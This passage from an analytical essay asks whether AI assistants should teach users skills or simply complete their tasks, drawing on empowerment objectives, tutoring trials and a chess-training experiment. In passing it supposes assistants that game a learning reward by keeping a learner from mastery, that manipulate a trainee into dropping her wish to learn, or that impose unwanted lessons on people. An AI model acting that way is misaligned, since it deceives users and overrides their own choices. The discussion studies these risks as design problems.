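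Other trials suggest that AI can teach people who actually work with it. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor before a test with questions from the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. Students gained equally from AI and human tutoring. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain of 0.32 standard deviations from AI tools that instructors had designed for their own classes, measured mostly in supervised exams on paper.

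*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) compares the Maryland trial with a study of 6,000 middle school students in Arizona, where teachers also assigned the work. Half of the students solved at least two problems a week with an AI tutor, a high share for educational software. They scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less, but that may be only because they were more motivated.

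The most plausible explanation for the results is how students came to use the AI. Students used it and learned when a teacher built it into the lesson, but most didn't use it when it was one click away. We can't be sure of this explanation, because the trials also differ in country, age group, subject and comparison group.

The one-lesson model assumed that a lesson always works. Suppose the bookkeeper gives up the full 2 bits but has only a one-in-three chance of learning the seven new reports, because she clicks through the hints without thinking. The expected reserve value drops from 3 bits to 1, and the break-even loss rate at γ = 0.9 rises from 0.8% to 2.8%. An assistant that assumed everyone learns from its lessons would teach too often. It could estimate her chance of learning by checking whether she can build the next report alone.

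These trials don't provide the other number, how much is lost by taking time for a lesson, because the students were in class to learn. Their AI lessons mostly replaced other lessons, while lessons for the bookkeeper would delay reports that someone is waiting for.

### How much should learning count?

Proximal State Nudging and the program by Buçinca and colleagues both reward learning directly, so a designer has to decide how much learning counts. An empowerment objective has no separate term for learning. A skill counts only for the power it will bring, so the horizon and the loss rate determine its weight.

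One can calculate that weight in the one-lesson model. Suppose an assistant maximizes the sum of the bookkeeper's power this week and w times the weekly power she will gain when she is alone. A lesson takes 2 bits from her power this week and adds 3 bits to her weekly power alone, so the assistant teaches if w is above 0.67. It makes the same choice as an assistant that maximizes the discounted sum of her power if w equals the discounted number of weeks she can expect to spend without it. At a loss rate of 1%, that number is 0.02 at γ = 0.5, 0.83 at γ = 0.9 and about 50 at γ = 0.99. If the assistant is certain to stay, it is 0 at every γ.

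An assistant with a fixed weight of w = 1 gives the lesson even if it will never leave, so it doesn't let her skills disappear just because it is reliable. Its designer also doesn't have to forecast outages or give it a false belief about them. But it would teach with no more urgency in the last week before a planned retirement, when the skill is about to become essential, than at any other time. It would also teach her to make a report that the charity is about to abolish, unless the designer included only useful skills in the reward.

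The weights of 0.5 in Proximal State Nudging are harder to interpret, because learnability and task reward have different units. On the racetrack, the task reward was the inverse of a path's length. Measuring the track in feet instead of meters would make the reward about a third as large and shift the balance toward learning, unless the designer first put both terms on a common scale. A 10% weight on unassisted competence avoids this problem because both terms are measured in bits.

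The choice of reward also matters. Proximal State Nudging rewards an assistant for putting people in situations they can learn from, and this reward shrinks once they have learned. An assistant that planned years ahead could therefore get more reward by keeping the bookkeeper close to understanding formulas than by letting her master them. The existing algorithm plans only a short way ahead, so it has little opportunity to do this. Buçinca and colleagues reward correct answers on later questions, which gives an assistant no reason to hold a learner back, although the assistant could teach her only how to answer those questions.

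Goal-attainment power without the assistant would be a better target than either, because it rises with mastery and covers every goal on the list. It is also much harder to measure, since it requires knowing how well the bookkeeper would do at each goal alone. A designer could use it to decide how much a skill is worth, and use learnability to find a way to teach it with little effort. For example, the seven new reports might be worth 3 bits a week to the bookkeeper without the assistant, and the donations report might be the best one, by learnability, to leave to her this afternoon.

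## Should the assistant teach someone who only wants the task done?

The bookkeeper may not want to make reports herself, perhaps because she dislikes spreadsheets or plans to retire in the spring. An assistant that maximizes her empowerment takes neither reason into account. If she never needs the seven kinds of report the lesson teaches her to make, she has given up a week of faster work for nothing.

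The same difficulty arises when two people send an identical request. The secretary of a running club needs a short program to merge two sign-up lists before tonight's race. A trainee programmer needs the same program for a course exercise. If they are equally skilled and equally likely to lose access to the assistant, an assistant whose objective ignores their goals will treat them the same way, which is probably wrong for one of them.

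### Wanting different things for people than they want

Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, argued that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values. More power helps with almost any long-term goal, so the AI could empower people and leave the goals to them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that people value fun and the absence of suffering as ends in themselves. An AI that pursued only their empowerment "would want different things for us, than we want for ourselves." In a longer reply, *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), Byrnes worried that such an AI would not want people to "cash in" their power for the things they value, and would prefer that they stopped wanting to.

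Cannell conceded that a far-sighted AI would favor saving over spending, and proposed matching the AI's discount rate to people's own and adding a learned model of what they want in the short term. Cannell also suggested setting a fixed date. If an AI were built to maximize people's power in 2048, its objective would not depend on how they used that power in 2049. Byrnes agreed that this would remove the specific problem, but a fixed date would only postpone the bookkeeper's freedom. An assistant that maximized what she could do by the end of March would leave her alone in April, but until then it would count every afternoon off as a loss.

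Cannell also replies that an AI more capable than humans could produce wealth for people more easily than it could turn them into better producers, so it would probably do the hard work itself. In the one-lesson model, too, an assistant that was certain to stay never taught. But this protects people from unwanted lessons only while the assistant expects to stay. A designer who adds a loss rate to prevent dependence also gives the assistant a reason to teach people who would rather not learn. With the pessimistic loss rate that Heitzig and Potham suggest, an assistant with γ = 0.99 would give the bookkeeper her lesson even if she had to give up as much as 37 weeks of having every report built for her.

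### The case for doing the task

People rely on tools and specialists all their lives. Most drivers can't repair a gearbox, and few patients could read their own scans. Learning a skill also takes time from other things. If an assistant handles forty kinds of task for the club secretary, and each would take him a day to learn, he would need eight working weeks to learn them all, which he might prefer to spend coaching. The objective includes that lost coaching time only if coaching is on its list of goals.

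A person may ask an AI only for things that take too much effort to do himself. He might love to be able to play like a concert pianist but not want to spend years practicing. Someone who bought a satellite navigation device as soon as shops sold them, and gave up an instrument early, may regret neither. He can accept that skills atrophy and that a company may exploit his dependence, and still think the shortcut is worth it for chores.

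Some of the tasks people hand over aren't chores. A musician needs something to express as well as technical skill, and an AI that delivers a finished piece hasn't helped someone who wanted to express something. Given the same philosophical problem, one person wants to work it out themselves, while another would be delighted to get the right answer from a machine. An assistant therefore has to know why someone is doing an activity to tell whether they would welcome a lesson.

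### How an AI can do harm without being used

The case for doing the task is weaker if people's requests don't reflect what they want. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) models one way this can happen. In standard economics, an extra option can't hurt someone who plans sensibly, because she can ignore it. The paper assumes that resisting temptation takes effort, so an AI can make a person worse off even if she never uses it.

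In their model, a junior researcher chooses in each period between a quick project, which pays 1 immediately if it succeeds, and a long project, which pays more but only in the next period. She can do either one alone or hand it to an AI. The AI succeeds more often than she does, but she becomes skilled only by working alone. Her choice also carries a cost:

Self-control cost = α × (best immediate payoff available − immediate payoff of her choice)²

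Here α is how hard she finds it to resist. Suppose that α is 1, that she succeeds 40% of the time and the AI 80%, and that a successful long project is worth 2 after discounting. Without the AI, her best expected immediate payoff is 0.4, from the quick project. The long project has no immediate payoff, so its value is 0.4 × 2 − 0.4² = 0.64. With the AI, her best expected immediate payoff rises to 0.8, and the value of doing the long project herself falls to 0.4 × 2 − 0.8² = 0.16.

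| Her choice | Value when there is no AI | Value when an AI is available |
|---|---|---|
| Quick project, alone | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Long project, alone | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Quick project, with the AI | – | 0.80 |
| Long project, with the AI | – | 0.96 |

If her discount factor is above about 0.95, she still works alone because she wants to become skilled. But she now picks the quick project, whereas without AI she would have picked the long one, and the period is worth 0.24 to her instead of 0.64. A less patient researcher gives the long project to the AI and never becomes skilled.

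The AI can also lead people to learn when they otherwise wouldn't. Some people in the model prefer to stay unskilled because skill would raise the immediate payoffs they have to resist. An AI can make staying unskilled so much less attractive that they learn after all, but they are still worse off than they would have been without the AI.

The switch from the long project to the quick one depends on the squared term. If the cost were proportional to the temptation, the AI would lower the value of both kinds of unaided work equally, and she would keep her original choice but still be worse off. The model also assumes that a skilled person does better alone than with the AI, which is false wherever the AI outperforms experts. The model's AI can only take over a whole project, so the results don't cover an assistant that gives hints. Fudenberg and Levine suggest training rules and staged access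 to AI as possible responses.

Adding an option never lowers channel capacity, so that measure can't capture this harm. Goal-attainment power can capture it if the assistant models the person as someone who may give in to temptation, because the offer of finished work would then lower her chance of reaching any goal that requires practice.

### Chess players who knew better

*Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani, 2025) reports a 12-week experiment on what learners do when help is always available. The participants were 216 chess-club members. They had at least a year of training, and about half were 18 or younger, according to *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026).

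The project's web page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, describes the design. Everyone played against a chess program set to their level and saw an alert when a position contained an important opportunity. After the move, the program either confirmed that the player had found the best move or explained what they had missed. One randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move at any time.

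Players with a button for requesting AI help improved by 30%, and those without it by 64%. Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that requests rose from about five per game in the first week to eleven in the last. The players understood that this was hurting their learning. One, quoted in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*, said, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." The gap between the groups remained in tests some weeks after the training ended. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports that the harm also lasted in Barcaui's trial with undergraduates, with a gap of eleven percentage points on a surprise test after 45 days.

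Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games, and many said that using it spoiled their sense of accomplishment. If learning were proportional to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would reduce a gain of 64% to about 49%. Less practice would then account for a little under half of the gap, and the rest would come from learning less per game. Poulidis attributes the loss in learning to requests for help with positions that were hard but manageable. Help with trivial or hopeless positions did little harm, but this part of the evidence is weaker because players chose when to click. Strong players overused the button as much as beginners did. The button also reduced learning among more motivated players, though by less.

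The experiment compared two kinds of AI help and had no group without AI. Its participants had all joined a training program to improve, so it is good evidence that an assistant shouldn't take each of the trainee programmer's requests at face value. It doesn't apply to the club secretary, who isn't trying to learn anything. Restrictions can backfire even for learners. In a different experiment, students with unrestricted access to an AI tutor scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than students who had to read by themselves first.

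Liu and colleagues argue in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* that the best human collaborators know when not to help. An assistant needs to know something about the person's goals to make the same judgment.

### Weighting goals by what the assistant learns

Heitzig and Potham began without any beliefs about people's actual goals because they wanted to find out whether such an assistant could be useful as well as safe. At the end of their 2026 paper they suggest a middle ground. The assistant would start out ignorant, learn about the person's goals from evidence, and replace the plain sum over possible goals with a weighted average:

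I = log₂ ( w₁ × C₁^ζ + w₂ × C₂^ζ + … + wₙ × Cₙ^ζ )

The weights w add up to 1, and each is the assistant's current estimate of how likely the person is to have that goal. An assistant that never updated them would be purely empowering, while one that updated them quickly would be close to an ordinary assistant that infers what a person wants and helps with it.

Take the two people who want the script, with just two possible goals: having the merged list tonight, and being able to write such a script alone next month. Suppose that if the assistant writes the script, the chances of reaching these goals are 1 and 0.1. If it teaches, they are 0.7 and 0.8. With ζ = 2, the scores are:

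| Weight on being able to write it alone | Assistant writes the script | Assistant teaches | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no knowledge of the person) | −0.99 bits | −0.82 bits | Teaching |
| 10% (the club secretary) | −0.15 bits | −0.99 bits | Writing |
| 80% (the trainee) | −2.27 bits | −0.71 bits | Teaching |

If the assistant knows nothing about the secretary or the trainee, it teaches both, and the secretary may miss the race. Once it has learned their goals, it serves both well. Teaching is the better choice when the weight on the skill is above about 45%. This holds even if the assistant never goes away, because the trainee wants the skill itself, and finished code would not give it to her.

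The weights are hard to learn. Suppose the assistant starts with a 50% estimate that a person wants to learn, and believes that people who only want a result ask for finished code 95% of the time, while people who want to learn do so 60% of the time. A single request for finished code lowers its estimate to 39%, and it writes the script. After five such requests, the estimate is 9%. A trainee who behaved like the chess players would soon convince the assistant that she didn't want to learn. If trainees near a deadline ask for finished code just as often as everyone else, their requests provide no evidence either way, and the assistant needs other evidence, such as what the trainee told it when she began the course.

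Learned weights also give the assistant an incentive to change what the trainee wants. The best score in the table is −0.15 bits with someone who wants only the script and −0.71 bits with someone who wants the skill. An assistant that planned far enough ahead could therefore raise its score by talking the trainee out of learning to program. The purely empowering assistant has no such incentive, because its weights stay the same if her wants change.

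### Reliance a person would endorse on reflection

Anthropic trains its assistant Claude partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character the company hopes Claude will have. The document accepts reliance on Claude if it is of a kind "that a person would endorse on reflection." For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The document makes an exception for people who have said they want to improve their own abilities, and for cases where Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in the person's interest.

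By this standard, Claude gives the club secretary his script without a lesson. It gives the trainee hints if she has said she is learning, or if her request obviously comes from a course. If she pastes in the exercise with no context, Claude can't tell her apart from the secretary. Her school could solve this problem, because the document lets businesses that build on Claude restrict what Claude does for their users. A programming school, for example, might rule out complete solutions. Some learners welcome such limits. One participant who used the assistant in *HelpCoach* (2026), which guides learners in how they ask for help, said that with ChatGPT they would have pasted in the whole code. Participants also retained more of what they had learned than those who used a baseline system.

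If the trainee insists on finished code, two of the aims Askell and colleagues set for Claude conflict. They want Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives, and in a related example Claude voices its concerns about a way of fixing a bug and then fixes it as asked. They also want Claude to give weight to people's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. They leave the balance to Claude's judgment and acknowledge that its behavior may not always match their intentions.

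What people want on reflection is a better guide than what they ask for in cases like that of the chess players, who chose to press the button and knew that it hurt their chess. But reflective judgment can also be wrong. Someone who has never programmed can't easily judge how useful the skill would be to her. Someone who has relied on an assistant for ten years may endorse the arrangement mainly because learning now seems too hard, so dependence could meet the standard of reflective approval just by lasting long enough.

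The assistant could avoid some of this by asking the trainee at the start of the course how much help she wants, and letting her change the setting only between sessions. She would still decide how to learn, but she would do so when she isn't stuck on a problem. Hamsa Bastani, one of the researchers who ran the chess experiment, suggests a milder version in Knowledge at Wharton, which is to delay hints by perhaps 30 seconds or limit the number per session.

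### Must people be able to check the AI's work?

Some skills may be worth teaching even to people who don't want to learn them, most plausibly the ability to tell whether the AI has done what they asked. Suppose one script in ten has a serious hidden fault, and a person who knows how to test scripts finds and fixes four out of five such faults. Her chance of getting a working script rises from 90% to 98%, which adds about 0.25 bits each time. In the one-lesson model, this would be just enough to justify a 2-bit lesson at γ = 0.9, even if the assistant never leaves. If only one script in a hundred is faulty, the skill adds 0.02 bits and the lesson isn't worth giving.

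This calculation includes only the user's own power. If the club secretary's script drops six runners from the list, those runners can't start the race. The secretary can waive his own interest in learning to check the script, but the runners also have an interest in his learning this, which he can't waive for them.

Another argument for teaching is that people need to be able to judge AI's work in order to oversee it. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to give the highest priority to not undermining people's ability to understand and correct AI, because training could leave a model with harmful values or mistaken views that nobody has noticed. This is a weaker demand than teaching every user to oversee AI. But if people gradually lost the ability to judge AI's work because each found it convenient not to learn, little oversight would be left to protect. No single user's request would have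 caused this, so asking each user what she would endorse might never reveal the problem.

The best argument against teaching is that people have never had to check specialists' work themselves. Patients depend on licensing and second opinions, and charities hire auditors. Automated tests and professional reviewers will catch more software errors than a club secretary with an hour's training. A short lesson might even do harm by giving him false confidence in a script he can't really judge. Some of the AI's work may also be too difficult for any lesson to explain. Heitzig and Potham note that an assistant doing research could report findings that only it can understand.

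The need to check what AI systems produce is a good reason for society to have enough people who can judge it, but a much weaker reason to teach every user to program. An individual's duty to check is strongest when a mistake would hurt others and nobody else will look at the work. Even then, the assistant can usually help without a full lesson. It could write the secretary's script at once and suggest that, before the race, he look up a few names from each sign-up list in the merged list.
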